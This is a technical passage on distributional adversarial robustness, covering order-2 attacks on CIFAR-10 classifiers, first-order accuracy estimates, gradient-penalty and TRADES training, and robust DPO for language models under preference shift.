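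The search starts from a correctly classified image and picks the highest-scoring wrong classes (three for CIFAR-10). For each class, it takes up to 16 steps of length δ/4 in the direction that most raises that class's score relative to the correct one. When the network misclassifies the image, the search repeatedly halves the last step to find a misclassified image closer to the original. It keeps the closest one found across all the classes.

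The attacker then solves a linear program to find how much of each image's probability mass to move. For the error rate, this is the problem Blanchet and Murthy analysed, in which the attacker first moves the images nearest to being misclassified.

This lowers accuracy a lot. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with order 2, ℓ∞ movements and δ = 8/255. The last column uses the new search. The column before it keeps the candidates from the rectified attack, refines them by halving and divides the budget optimally.

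| Network | Clean | Rectified attack | Same attack, budget reallocated | New search, budget reallocated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.59% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Xu) | 93.69% | 52.38% | 41.55% | 40.76% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang) | 93.25% | 55.57% | 42.80% | 38.32% |

The first attack column closely matches the earlier experiments, in which Bai and colleagues measured 46.58% accuracy for the same ResNet-18. The rectified attack therefore overstated this network's order-2 accuracy by at least 21 percentage points. Across ten CIFAR-10 networks, one of them undefended, average accuracy falls from 45.6% under the rectified attack to 29.5% under the new one. The new attack takes an average of 21 minutes per network, compared with 49 for the method that uses the rectified attack's candidates.

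The ranking of the networks can also depend on the attack. The larger WideResNet does better than the smaller one under the rectified attack but worse under the new attack. Small differences in accuracy under one distributional attack are therefore weak evidence about which network is more robust.

The search, as Le and colleagues state it, doesn't clip pixel values to the valid range, so some of its errors may not be valid images. This probably explains little of the improvement, because refining and reallocating the rectified attack's candidates already lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by 15 points. The rectified attack clips its images, and halving the path between two valid images gives another valid image.

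The new figures are still upper bounds on the true adversarial accuracy. The search stops at a distance of 4δ and may miss closer errors. At p = ∞, it left the ResNet-18 with 58.54% accuracy, while AutoAttack lowered it to 55.54%, so the search misses some errors even within δ.

### Estimating accuracy from the loss

An attack can only give an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, because a better attack may exist. Bai and colleagues use the first-order estimate to obtain an approximate lower bound. They estimate the ratio of adversarial accuracy A_δ to clean accuracy A, which is the share of its accuracy that the classifier retains under attack.

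Let C(0) and W(0) be the mean losses on correctly classified and misclassified images. The overall mean loss is then

V(0) = A·C(0) + (1 − A)·W(0) = W(0) − A( W(0) − C(0) ).

Now consider the attack that lowers accuracy most. Suppose that the images it leaves correctly classified have a mean loss of at least C(0), and that the misclassified ones have a mean loss of at least W(0). Since V(δ) is the largest loss any attack can cause,

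V(δ) ≥ W(0) − A_δ( W(0) − C(0) ).

Solving the two lines for A and A_δ and dividing gives

A_δ/A ≥ ( W(0) − V(δ) ) / ( W(0) − V(0) ) ≈ ( W(0) − V(0) − δΥ ) / ( W(0) − V(0) ).

For example, if W(0) = 2.3, V(0) = 0.5 and δΥ = 0.31, the estimate is 1.49/1.8 ≈ 0.83. A network with 90% clean accuracy would keep an accuracy of at least 74.5% under attack. For this network C(0) = 0.3, so under the formula's assumptions each new error raises the loss on that image by 2.0. A rise of 0.31 in the average loss therefore allows new errors on at most 15.5% of the images.

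Bai and colleagues also compute a second version, replacing V(0) + δΥ with the mean loss on the once-shifted images, and report the smaller of the two. Dividing the accuracy on those shifted images by A gives an upper bound on the ratio, which is valid at every δ because the shifted images lie within the budget.

### The separation assumption

To justify the lower bound, Bai and colleagues assume that for every distribution in the ball, the distribution of correctly classified images differs from the original one by less than order δ, and that the same holds for misclassified images. They interpret this to mean that the classes are well separated, so a small attack rarely succeeds.

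Taken literally, the assumption fails for every finite data set with no image exactly on a decision boundary. Suppose an attacker moves every image by a distance δ, too small to change any classification and much smaller than the distance between any two images. Both groups have then moved by δ, which is not less than order δ.

The derivation above needs only a weaker condition, that neither mean loss falls under the most damaging attack. Even this is doubtful for cross-entropy, because an attacker who wants errors can stop just beyond the decision boundary, where Le and colleagues show the loss can be as low as log 2 ≈ 0.69. New errors may have much lower losses than the old ones. In the example, suppose every correctly classified image has a loss of 0.3 and the attacker raises it to 0.69 on some of them. The same total rise of 0.31 then allows errors on a further 79% of the images instead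 of 15.5%.

One bound needs no such assumption. Every misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, so the error rate is at most V(δ)/log 2. With V(δ) = 0.81, however, this bound is 117%, so it doesn't restrict the error rate.

With the rectified loss, W(0) is always zero, so new errors cannot lower it. The mean loss on the remaining correct images can still fall, because the attacker first misclassifies the images nearest the boundary. Suppose all images are correctly classified at first, half with a loss of −0.1 and half with a loss of −0.9. If the attacker pushes the first half across the boundary, accuracy halves, but the mean loss rises only from −0.5 to −0.45. The formula would give a ratio of 0.9 for this rise. The formula would give a valid bound only if another attack with the same budget could raise the loss much further.

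Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the worst-case loss doesn't determine accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that worst-case loss and adversarial accuracy always rank classifiers the same way only if the loss takes one value for correct answers and a higher one for errors. These values may depend on the label, but the difference between them must be the same for every label.

Worst-case loss and adversarial accuracy can disagree sharply about which classifier is better. A two-class classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 never makes an error, and its loss is always 0.673. Another classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on the original data, but an attacker can move 95% of the mass to a point where this probability is just under 0.5. Its worst-case loss is about 0.66, slightly lower than the first classifier's, even though its adversarial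 accuracy is 5%. Le and colleagues found a trained CIFAR-10 network with both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than a ResNet-18 under their attacks at every order they tested.

### How close the estimates come, and how long they take

The estimates work better at small budgets than these objections might suggest. In Bai and colleagues' results, one network retains 86.8% of its accuracy under pointwise attack with a budget of 4/255, and the two estimates are 85.4% and 89.2%. At order 2 with a budget of 1/255, the same network retains 95.8%, and the estimates are 84.2% and 97.6%.

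At order 2, the lower estimate is much less consistent. At 1/255, it is about 2 to 20 percentage points below the attacked ratio, depending on the network. Part of this gap may be due to the rectified attack used to measure the reference accuracies, since the new method improved on that attack so much at 8/255.

The estimates' main advantage is speed. Bai and colleagues report these times, in seconds, for 100 CIFAR-10 images under a pointwise budget of 8/255.

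| Architecture | AutoAttack | Both estimates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 175 | 0.49 | 360 |
| ResNet-50 | 271 | 0.17 | 1,600 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 401 | 0.55 | 730 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 456 | 0.53 | 860 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,369 | 1.46 | 1,600 |

At these rates, scoring a WideResNet-34-10 on all 10,000 test images takes nearly 13 hours with AutoAttack and less than a minute with the estimates. AutoAttack is unusually slow, though. A 50-step gradient attack took between 1 and 12 hours per network, and the estimates are about 50 times faster than that, roughly as expected since they replace 50 steps with one.

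### When the lower bound is too high

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the estimated lower bound on adversarial accuracy is higher than the accuracy under AutoAttack for some networks. True adversarial accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under any permitted attack, so the bounds for these networks are wrong.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to the linear approximation. Under pointwise attack, the worst-case cross-entropy curves upwards as δ grows, so V(0) + δΥ is too low and the bound is too high. If the loss in the earlier example actually rises by 0.50 instead of 0.31, the bound should be 0.72, not 0.83. If AutoAttack then leaves the network with 75% of its clean accuracy, that result violates the linear bound of 0.83 but is consistent with the corrected bound of 0.72.

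For the rectified loss at order 2, the worst-case loss tends to curve downwards, so the linear estimate of the loss is too high and the accuracy bound is too low. This error is conservative and helps explain the large gaps at order 2.

A suggested rule of thumb is to compute V(δ) again with a 5-step attack and compare the resulting bound with the one-step version. If the two are close, the linear approximation is probably good. If they differ, the modeller uses the 5-step value and perhaps checks it against 10 steps. This seems sensible, but agreement doesn't prove that the bound is valid, because a multi-step attack can also miss the worst case, leaving V(δ) too low and the bound too high.

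### Why an asymptotic bound is not a certificate

A certificate for a budget of 8/255 proves that no attack within that budget can push accuracy below a stated level. Bai and colleagues' bound has an o(δ) error, like the slope theorem, so it doesn't guarantee a level of accuracy at any particular budget.

Two networks can have the same W(0), V(0) and Υ but very different losses a short distance from the data. The formula gives both the same score, although an attacker may be able to fool one far more often. To turn the estimate into a certificate, the modeller would need an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change, as in Gao's error bound, and a replacement for the separation assumption.

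Bai and colleagues called these "certified bounds" in the first version of their paper and "asymptotically certified bounds" in the final one. The second name is more accurate, but "estimate" would be clearer, because the lower bound can be too high at a standard test budget.

### The guarantee for unseen images

Bai and colleagues also apply the bound to images that the network hasn't seen. If the training and test sets both lie within ε of the true distribution, they lie within 2ε of each other. Test accuracy is then at least the training accuracy times the retained share at budget 2ε, again up to an error that is small relative to ε. For N training images, M test images and n inputs per image, they give this a probability of at least

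1 − 2K exp( −K εⁿ min(M, N) ),

where K is a constant that depends on p and n.

This guarantee is of no practical use for CIFAR-10. In the earlier bound on the expected distance between the training data and the true distribution, the factor N^(−1/n) is about 0.996 for N = 50,000 and n = 3,072, while the largest possible ℓ∞ distance between two images is 1. The probability is also uninformative, because εⁿ is about 10^(−4619) at ε = 8/255, and the constant in the exponent would have to be around 10^4615 for 10,000 test images to make a difference.

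The distance between images with different labels is infinite, so two distributions with different class proportions are infinitely far apart. This is another problem, because even a large random sample almost never has exactly the true class proportions. CIFAR-10 avoids it because its training and test sets contain equal numbers of images from each class by design, but most data sets aren't balanced.

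Bai and colleagues give a similar bound on how much accuracy an attack can remove under the true distribution. The bound adds a sampling term of 2Lδ/(W(0) − C(0)) to the estimate from the training data, where L is the largest rate at which the loss can change. The loss can rise by at most Lδ under attack, so the sampling term is at least twice the training-data estimate. In the example with a 15.5-point drop in accuracy, the bound becomes at least 46.5 points, even if L is no larger than Υ.

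For unaltered images from the same distribution, a held-out test set gives a much better guarantee. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 90%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, regardless of the number of pixels. Gao's radius of about 1/√N also avoids the dependence on dimension, but it concerns the worst-case loss, so a conclusion about accuracy would still require an assumption like separation.

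## Can the estimate be added to the training loss as a penalty?

A modeller who wants a network with a low worst-case loss can train it on the first-order estimate instead of the ordinary loss. The problem is then to find the θ that minimises

E_P[f(X, θ)] + δΥ(θ).

The second term is a gradient penalty. It favours networks whose loss changes slowly as the images change, and it doesn't require running attacks during training. In tests against pointwise attacks, these networks do nearly as well as networks trained on multi-step attacks when the attack budget is small, but they fall behind as the budget grows.

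### Differentiating through the input gradient

Training needs the gradient of Υ with respect to θ, but Υ already consists of gradients with respect to the images. Double backpropagation differentiates one through the other. The software runs a batch forwards and backwards to find the gradient g of each image's loss with respect to its pixels. It then computes the penalty from the sizes of these gradients and differentiates the penalty with respect to θ. The result is

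∇_θΥ = Υ^(1−q) E_P[ ‖g‖∗^(q−1) ∇_θ⟨g, h⟩ ],

where h is the best direction of movement for g. By the envelope argument used earlier, h can stay fixed while we differentiate. Bai and colleagues print this formula with the signs of the entries of g in place of h. That is right for ℓ∞ movements but not for Euclidean ones.

For example, take the loss (θx − 1)² with a single data point x = 2 and θ = 0.6. The gradient with respect to x is 2θ(θx − 1) = 0.24, and differentiating this with respect to θ gives 4θx − 2 = 2.8. The ordinary loss contributes 0.8 to the training gradient. At δ = 0.1 the penalty adds 0.28, for a total of 1.08.

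The last step has to go back through both the forward pass and the first backward pass, so the software must keep the intermediate results of both in memory. Ordinary training can discard those of the backward pass as it goes. Double backpropagation also takes longer. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) timed training steps for a large image classifier on eight graphics processors. An ordinary step took 0.75 seconds, a step with the penalty 1.85 seconds, and a step of adversarial training with a three-step attack 2.94 seconds. The ratio of these times is close to the 2:5:8 they expected from counting forward and backward passes separately.

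### Evaluating the loss at shifted inputs

The modeller can avoid the second derivative by comparing the loss at two nearby points. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, find the direction d in which the loss rises fastest, take a short step of length s along it, and approximate the size of the gradient by

( f(x + sd) − f(x) ) / s.

They treat d as a constant, so ordinary backpropagation is enough to differentiate this expression with respect to θ. They found this about 50% faster than double backpropagation on networks for CIFAR-10, and about 10% faster on smaller networks for handwritten digits.

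If the step is as long as the budget, the loss plus the penalty equals the loss at the shifted input, f(x + δd), so adding the penalty amounts to training on shifted data. In the example above, moving x from 2 to 2.1 gives a training gradient of 1.092, compared with 1.08 from double backpropagation. The difference is of order δ². Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) prove in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that, for pointwise attacks, training half on original images and half on images attacked with one step of size ε is, to first order, the same as adding a gradient penalty with weight ε/2.

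The two versions can differ a lot when the loss is strongly curved. For the earlier loss x + 1,000x², whose gradient at 0 is 1, a step of 0.01 gives a difference quotient of 11. Comparing the loss at two points therefore also discourages curvature. Finlay and Oberman see this as an advantage because curvature makes the linear estimate inaccurate. However, in their version for ℓ∞ attacks, the step moves each pixel by only about 0.05/255, so it measures curvature very close to the image and gives little information about what happens at 8/255.

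### Roots and batches

At p = ∞, the penalty is the mean of the images' gradient norms. At p = 2, it is their root mean square, so the same small reduction in gradient norm lowers the penalty more for an image with a larger norm, in proportion to that norm.

Training on small batches can bias the penalty because it contains the square root of the mean squared gradient norm. The mean over a random batch equals the mean over the whole data set on average, but its square root generally does not match the full-data root. Suppose a data set is split into two equally large batches with mean squared gradient norms of 1 and 9. The batch roots are 1 and 3, which average 2, but the root for the whole data set is √5 ≈ 2.24. Because the square root is concave, the batch roots are never too high on average.

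Computing Υ batch by batch also distorts the training gradient. At p = 2 the gradient contains the factor 1/Υ, which should be 0.45 for every image in this example but is 1 in the flat batch and 0.33 in the steep one. The images in the flat batch therefore count more than twice as much as they should, and the steep images, which matter most to an order-2 attacker, count too little.

Larger batches reduce the bias. If one image in a hundred has a gradient of size 1 and the rest have gradient zero, then Υ = 0.1 at p = 2. Estimates from batches of 128 images average about 0.082. With one image per batch, the average is 0.01, which is the slope for p = ∞, so the order-2 penalty becomes the pointwise penalty.

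Bai and colleagues propose a way around this in an appendix. They compute Υ^(1−q) over the whole training set at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep it fixed during the next epoch. They then use the current batch only to estimate the remaining expectation, which has no outer root. For CIFAR-10 this adds 50,000 image gradients per epoch, about as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training. The fixed factor becomes out of date as the network changes. If Υ halves during an epoch, the penalty is half as strong as it should be by the end. At p = ∞ the factor is 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

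Bai and colleagues also propose training on shifted images. This method shifts each image by the worst-case shift from the slope theorem, again using Υ from the previous epoch, and then trains the network on the shifted images as usual. At p = ∞, this is training on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. Bai and colleagues tested neither proposal in that paper.

### Squaring the gradient norm

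A simpler way to remove the root is to penalise the mean squared norm, cE_P[‖g‖∗²] for some weight c. This average is unbiased over batches. Finlay and Oberman derive it from an attacker who has no fixed budget but pays a price for movement, as in the penalised method of Sinha and colleagues. Suppose the price is λm² for moving an image a distance m, and the loss curves upwards by at most C. The net gain from moving an image with gradient size g is then at most

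gm + Cm²/2 − λm².

If λ is above C/2, the largest value is g²/(4λ − 2C). The average loss plus 1/(4λ − 2C) times the mean squared norm is therefore an upper bound on the penalised worst case, even when curvature is included. Nobody knows C for a real network, so the modeller chooses the weight c by trial and error.

The implied budget depends on the network, as it does with the fixed penalty coefficient in that method. Near a given network, the penalty cΥ² changes at the same rate as δΥ with δ held at 2cΥ, so the implied budget is larger for steep networks and shrinks as they become flatter.

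### From generalisation to robustness

Drucker and LeCun introduced double backpropagation in 1991, with an ℓ₂ gradient penalty. According to Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, they argued that a classifier should generalise better to new data if it is slightly less sensitive to changes in its inputs. In 2018, Ross and Doshi-Velez proposed the squared ℓ₂ penalty as a defence against adversarial attacks. Finlay and Oberman describe the evidence for such penalties up to 2019 as mixed, and say that none had been competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

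García Trillos and García Trillos reached a similar penalised objective in 2022, starting from a Wasserstein constraint. According to Bai and colleagues, that work was on neural ordinary differential equations, networks in which the input changes continuously instead of passing through separate layers.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a reason why ordinary networks need something like a penalty: their initial sensitivity to ℓ∞ attacks grows with the number of inputs. For a single neuron with d inputs, the usual initialisation gives each weight a variance of about 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every input in whichever direction increases the output, which changes the output by about d × 1/√d = √d per unit of movement in each input. They prove that the same growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of networks built from max(u, 0), almost regardless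 of how the layers are arranged. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so the slope Υ starts out about 7 times as large.

This growth persists after training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. Networks trained on these images were equally accurate at every size, but their ℓ₁ gradient norms grew roughly in proportion to √d. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed this dependence on size.

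In another experiment, small networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ gradient penalty, or with single-step or seven-step adversarial training. All the methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. This is good evidence that the linear term accounts for most of the damage at the tested budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. However, that budget is only about 1.3/255, a sixth of the usual 8/255.

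Penalising the ℓ₁ norm instead of the ℓ₂ norm also made little difference. The two norms were almost exactly proportional across the networks tested, as one would expect if the gradient's entries behave like uncorrelated numbers of similar size.

They found that as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and that the gap was wider for larger images. This is a concern for any penalty computed on training data, because a low Υ on the training set may be a poor guide to how sensitive the network is to changes in new images. A modeller who uses the penalty should at least measure Υ on held-out images too.

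### A comparison on CIFAR-10

Finlay and Oberman compared the squared ℓ₁ penalty with seven-step adversarial training on a moderate-sized network with max(u, 0) activations. They ran four attacks on 1,000 test images and kept the most successful one for each image. Some of the attacks use no gradients, so they can find errors that small gradients hide from the other attacks. The table gives accuracy when movements are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

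| Training | Clean | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Penalty, weight 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, weight 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Seven-step attack at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Seven-step attack at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

They conclude that the penalty is competitive with adversarial training and takes less than half the time. This is fair at 2/255, where the stronger penalty is within 2 points of the best result. At 8/255 it is 13 points behind the network trained on attacks of that size, although it is 7 points more accurate on clean images. The network trained on attacks at 2/255 beats the stronger penalty in all three columns.

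The penalty may have been too weak for a budget of 8/255, so the comparison at that budget is not a clean test of penalties in general. In the formula for ℓ∞ attacks, the difference quotient approximates the ℓ₁ norm divided by √3,072, so its square is about the squared norm divided by 3,072. With weight 1 and the factor of ½ in the objective, the implied budget is Υ/3072. This reaches 8/255 only when Υ is about 96, and the linear estimate of the rise in loss at that budget is then about 3. For a network with Υ = 16, the estimated rise at 8/255 is 0.5, but the implied budget in training is only 1.3/255.

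Finlay and Oberman also derive a lower bound on how far each image must move before the network misclassifies it. The bound depends on the size of the gradient and the largest error of the linear approximation. They could only estimate this error by sampling, and the resulting bound was sometimes too optimistic. For the network with the stronger penalty, it implied an error rate of at most 55.3% at a distance of 8/255, but their attacks achieved 58.7%.

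Training a larger network on ImageNet with a squared ℓ₂ penalty took about 33 hours on four GPUs, 60 to 70% longer than ordinary training. Under an ℓ∞ attack of size 2/255, the correct class was missing from the network's five highest-scoring classes for 53% of images, compared with 90% for a network trained without the penalty. At 8/255, the figure for the network trained with the penalty rose to 96%. Limited computing time prevented a comparison with a network trained on multi-step attacks.

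### ImageNet with smooth activations

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, and the penalty came much closer to adversarial training than earlier work suggested it would. They fine-tuned Swin-B, a transformer image classifier, for 100 epochs. Their objective is 0.8 times the cross-entropy plus 1.2 times the penalty. The penalty is the first-order estimate for a pointwise attacker, which is the mean ℓ₁ gradient norm times a budget of 4/255. Since only the ratio of the two weights affects where the minimum lies, the effective budget is 6/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, the combination of attacks described earlier.

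| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Three-step attack at 4/255 | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gap grows from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 points at 4/255, as expected if the penalty misses effects beyond first order. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training at a smaller budget might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 and lowering the cross-entropy weight to 0.6 increased accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. These weights give an effective budget of 9.3/255, more than twice the one tested, yet they recovered only about a fifth of the gap.

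They attribute the weak results of earlier penalties to the activation function. In ResNet-50, an older type of network that uses max(u, 0), they replaced this function with the smooth alternatives GELU and SiLU. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the penalty and with three-step attacks.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: attacked at 4/255 | Three-step: clean | Three-step: attacked at 4/255 |
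|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(u, 0) | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Smooth activations improve the penalty's result under attack by 23 points, but that of adversarial training by only 1 or 2. A single unit with output max(θx − 1, 0) and input x = 1 shows why. Its gradient with respect to x is zero when θ is below 1 and equals θ when θ is above 1. At θ = 0.99, both the gradient and its derivative with respect to θ are zero. Raising θ to 1.01 makes the gradient jump to 1.01, but double backpropagation, which computes that derivative, misses this jump. In a network with many thousands of such units, the penalty can change a lot in ways its computed derivative doesn't capture.

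Finlay and Oberman, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, also used networks with max(u, 0), and the penalty worked reasonably well, so smoothness isn't always necessary. It probably matters more for strong penalties, and the penalties in those two papers were weaker or were used for smaller budgets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that with a full-strength penalty, training collapsed even on smooth networks unless they used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, such as Adam, and began with a very low learning rate. Gradient norms change enormously at the start of training. The team measured published networks and found that the average ℓ₁ gradient norm of a standard Swin-B was about 100 times that of an adversarially trained one.

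The penalty and adversarial training also affect misclassified images differently. The adversarially trained Swin-B had large gradients on most of the images it got wrong, while the network trained with the penalty had small gradients on many of them. Misclassified images tend to have the largest cross-entropy gradients, so a penalty on the average gradient size affects them strongly, although flattening the loss there does not improve accuracy. This may account for part of the gap. The effect should be stronger at p = 2, because images with large gradients count for more.

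Methods other than shrinking the gradient norm can also make a network robust. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained Swin-B to concentrate its gradients on the edges of objects, without penalising their size, and it reached 35.02% accuracy at 4/255. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) compares the plain gradient penalty with its own regulariser on ResNet-18 networks, and reports that its regulariser gave clearly better accuracy under both ℓ∞ and ℓ₂ attacks.

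The ImageNet result is the strongest evidence for gradient penalties so far. With smooth activations and a budget of 4/255, training with the penalty reaches 92% of the accuracy under attack that three-step training does, in 63% of the time. The penalty has not been shown to match multi-step training at 8/255. All of these comparisons used pointwise attacks, so they provide little evidence about the root-mean-square penalty, which in theory is the right one for defending against an order-2 attacker.

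### Preferences and language models

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the order-2 penalty to language models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where somebody has marked one response as better. Let u be the log-probability that the model gives the preferred response minus the one it gives the other response, with both measured relative to a fixed reference model. The loss for the pair is

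log(1 + e^(−βu)),

where β is a positive constant. This is the logistic loss with margin βu, so training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other.

The people who use a model may have different preferences from those who labelled its training data. Xu and colleagues therefore put a Wasserstein ball around the distribution of prompts, responses and labels, and minimise the worst-case loss over it. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this method alongside Sahu and Wells's similar robust version of REBEL, another algorithm for learning from preferences.

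To make the problem tractable, Xu and colleagues replace the worst case with the average loss plus a budget times the root mean square of the gradient with respect to the data. They take this approximation from a theorem by Gao and colleagues on variation regularisation, which assumes that the budget shrinks like 1/√n for n data points. In the experiments, they set the penalty's weight by hand to 0.005 or 0.01, so the theorem doesn't establish how accurate the approximation is there.

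A loss has no gradient with respect to text tokens, because they are discrete. The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of real numbers called an embedding, and Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to these embeddings. The penalty therefore represents an attacker who can move every embedding a little, to positions that usually correspond to no token.

This attacker is a poor model of changes in preference. If a different group of people prefers the other response, the text stays the same and the label flips. The penalty contains only gradients with respect to the embeddings, so it doesn't account for label flips. It may still help by making the model less dependent on details of the training data, but it doesn't approximate the worst-case loss under changes in preference.

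Xu and colleagues also move further from the first-order estimate by dropping the root and adding the squared gradient norm to the loss of each example. They do this because large models train on many processors, each with only a few examples, so a root mean square computed on each processor would be very noisy. They justify the change by noting that √x < x when x is above 1, which makes the new penalty an upper bound on the old one. Below 1 the inequality reverses. With a mean square of 0.01, the old penalty uses the root, 0.1, while the new one uses 0.01 and is ten times too small.

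It is unclear whether the gradients are large enough for the squared norm to exceed 1. The norm of the loss gradient is β/(1 + e^(βu)) times the norm of the gradient of u. The experiments on Llama models use β = 0.01, so when u = 0, the norm of the gradient of u must exceed 200. In any case, the weight of a squared penalty is no longer a budget.

The theoretical guarantees apply to the exact worst-case loss, not the penalty. For models whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters (up to normalisation), Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the fitted robust parameters shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the sample size, while their bound for ordinary DPO shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the robust bound takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis could close this gap.

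### Results under shifted preferences

Xu and colleagues simulate changes in preference with reward models, which are networks that score responses. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on preferences that mostly favored text expressing fear, and tested it on preferences that gave increasing weight to anger. Ordinary DPO did best when the test preferences were close to the training preferences and got much worse as the difference grew. The model trained with the penalty stayed stable and did better under the shift.

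In another experiment, they trained a Llama model with one billion parameters on pairs of equally weighted objectives, such as helpfulness and coherence. They then scored it on five objectives, three of which were not used in training. Training with the penalty gave higher scores than ordinary DPO on all five. These results are encouraging, but the experiments used reward models in place of people throughout, and the improvement doesn't show that the penalty works for the reason the theory gives.

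Their other method uses a Kullback–Leibler ball, so it gives more weight to the pairs with the highest loss instead of moving the data. If some training pairs were labeled by people with minority preferences, this method can increase those pairs' share, which is closer to a real change in preferences than moving the data is. It also did well in both experiments.

The numerical results come from six standard benchmarks of general ability, such as instruction following and mathematics. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 0.33 with ordinary DPO, 0.34 with the gradient penalty and 0.39 with the Kullback–Leibler method. The gradient penalty raised the instruction-following score from 0.55 to 0.62 but lowered the mathematics score from 0.08 to 0.06. For the one-billion-parameter model, the gradient penalty and the Kullback–Leibler method both averaged about 0.29, compared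 with 0.28 for DPO. These benchmarks measure ability more than preference, so the scores are weak evidence about preference shift.

Xu and colleagues report results for only the Kullback–Leibler method on their eight-billion-parameter model. They lacked the computing resources to run the gradient penalty at that size, because it needs two gradient computations per step. The Kullback–Leibler method reweights the examples using only their losses, which training already computes.

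## How is a network fine-tuned against a distributional attack budget?

Researchers have mostly tested gradient penalties against pointwise attacks. In 2025, Bai and colleagues proposed a method that trains directly against an order-2 attacker. It fine-tunes a network that already resists pointwise attacks, continuing its training for a short time with a new objective. The method uses the linear estimate to set how much of the attack budget each batch of images receives. It then runs an ordinary attack with many gradient steps within that budget, so it saves only part of the computation.

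### The TRADES objective

The new objective extends TRADES, a method for training against pointwise attacks. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) start from the fact that the error rate under attack is the sum of the error rate on clean images and the boundary error. The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

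Lowering the error rate on clean inputs can raise the error rate under attack. In one example, the inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, which is cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels, and the attacker can move each input by ε. A classifier that follows the strips makes no errors on clean inputs but misclassifies every input under attack. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time with or without the attack, so it has the lower error rate under attack.

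TRADES replaces the two error rates with smooth losses. Let F(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. *SORA* (2026), which uses TRADES as a comparison method, states the version for several classes as minimising

E_P[ f(X, θ) + β sup { KL( F(X) ‖ F(X + z) ) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ } ],

where f is the cross-entropy on the clean image and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between two lists of class probabilities. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards agreement between the clean and attacked outputs. The usual settings for CIFAR-10 are β = 6 and a ten-step attack.

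For example, suppose a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The cross-entropy is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total loss is 0.105 + 6 × 0.226 ≈ 1.46. Most of the loss comes from the divergence, even though the network classifies both images correctly.

Zhang and colleagues report that TRADES networks kept an accuracy of about 57% under attacks that left earlier defences with at most about 47%.

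### Limiting the attacker on average

The distributional version keeps the first term and gives the attacker a shared budget in the second. For order 2 the objective is

E_P[ f(X, θ) ] + β sup { E[ KL( F(X) ‖ F(X + Z) ) ] : E[‖Z‖²] ≤ δ² }.

Bui and colleagues had already put several training methods, including TRADES, into one Wasserstein framework in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (2022). Their loss can depend on both the original image and the moved one, as TRADES's agreement term requires. At p = ∞, this gives the original TRADES objective.

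The split into clean error and boundary error also works for an order-2 attacker, who has no reason to move an image that the network already gets wrong. But the boundary error is larger than for a pointwise attacker. In the strip example with δ = 0.1ε, a pointwise attacker can push 20% of the inputs across a boundary. An order-2 attacker with the same δ can push about 49% across by leaving inputs near the middle of a strip in place and moving the others farther.

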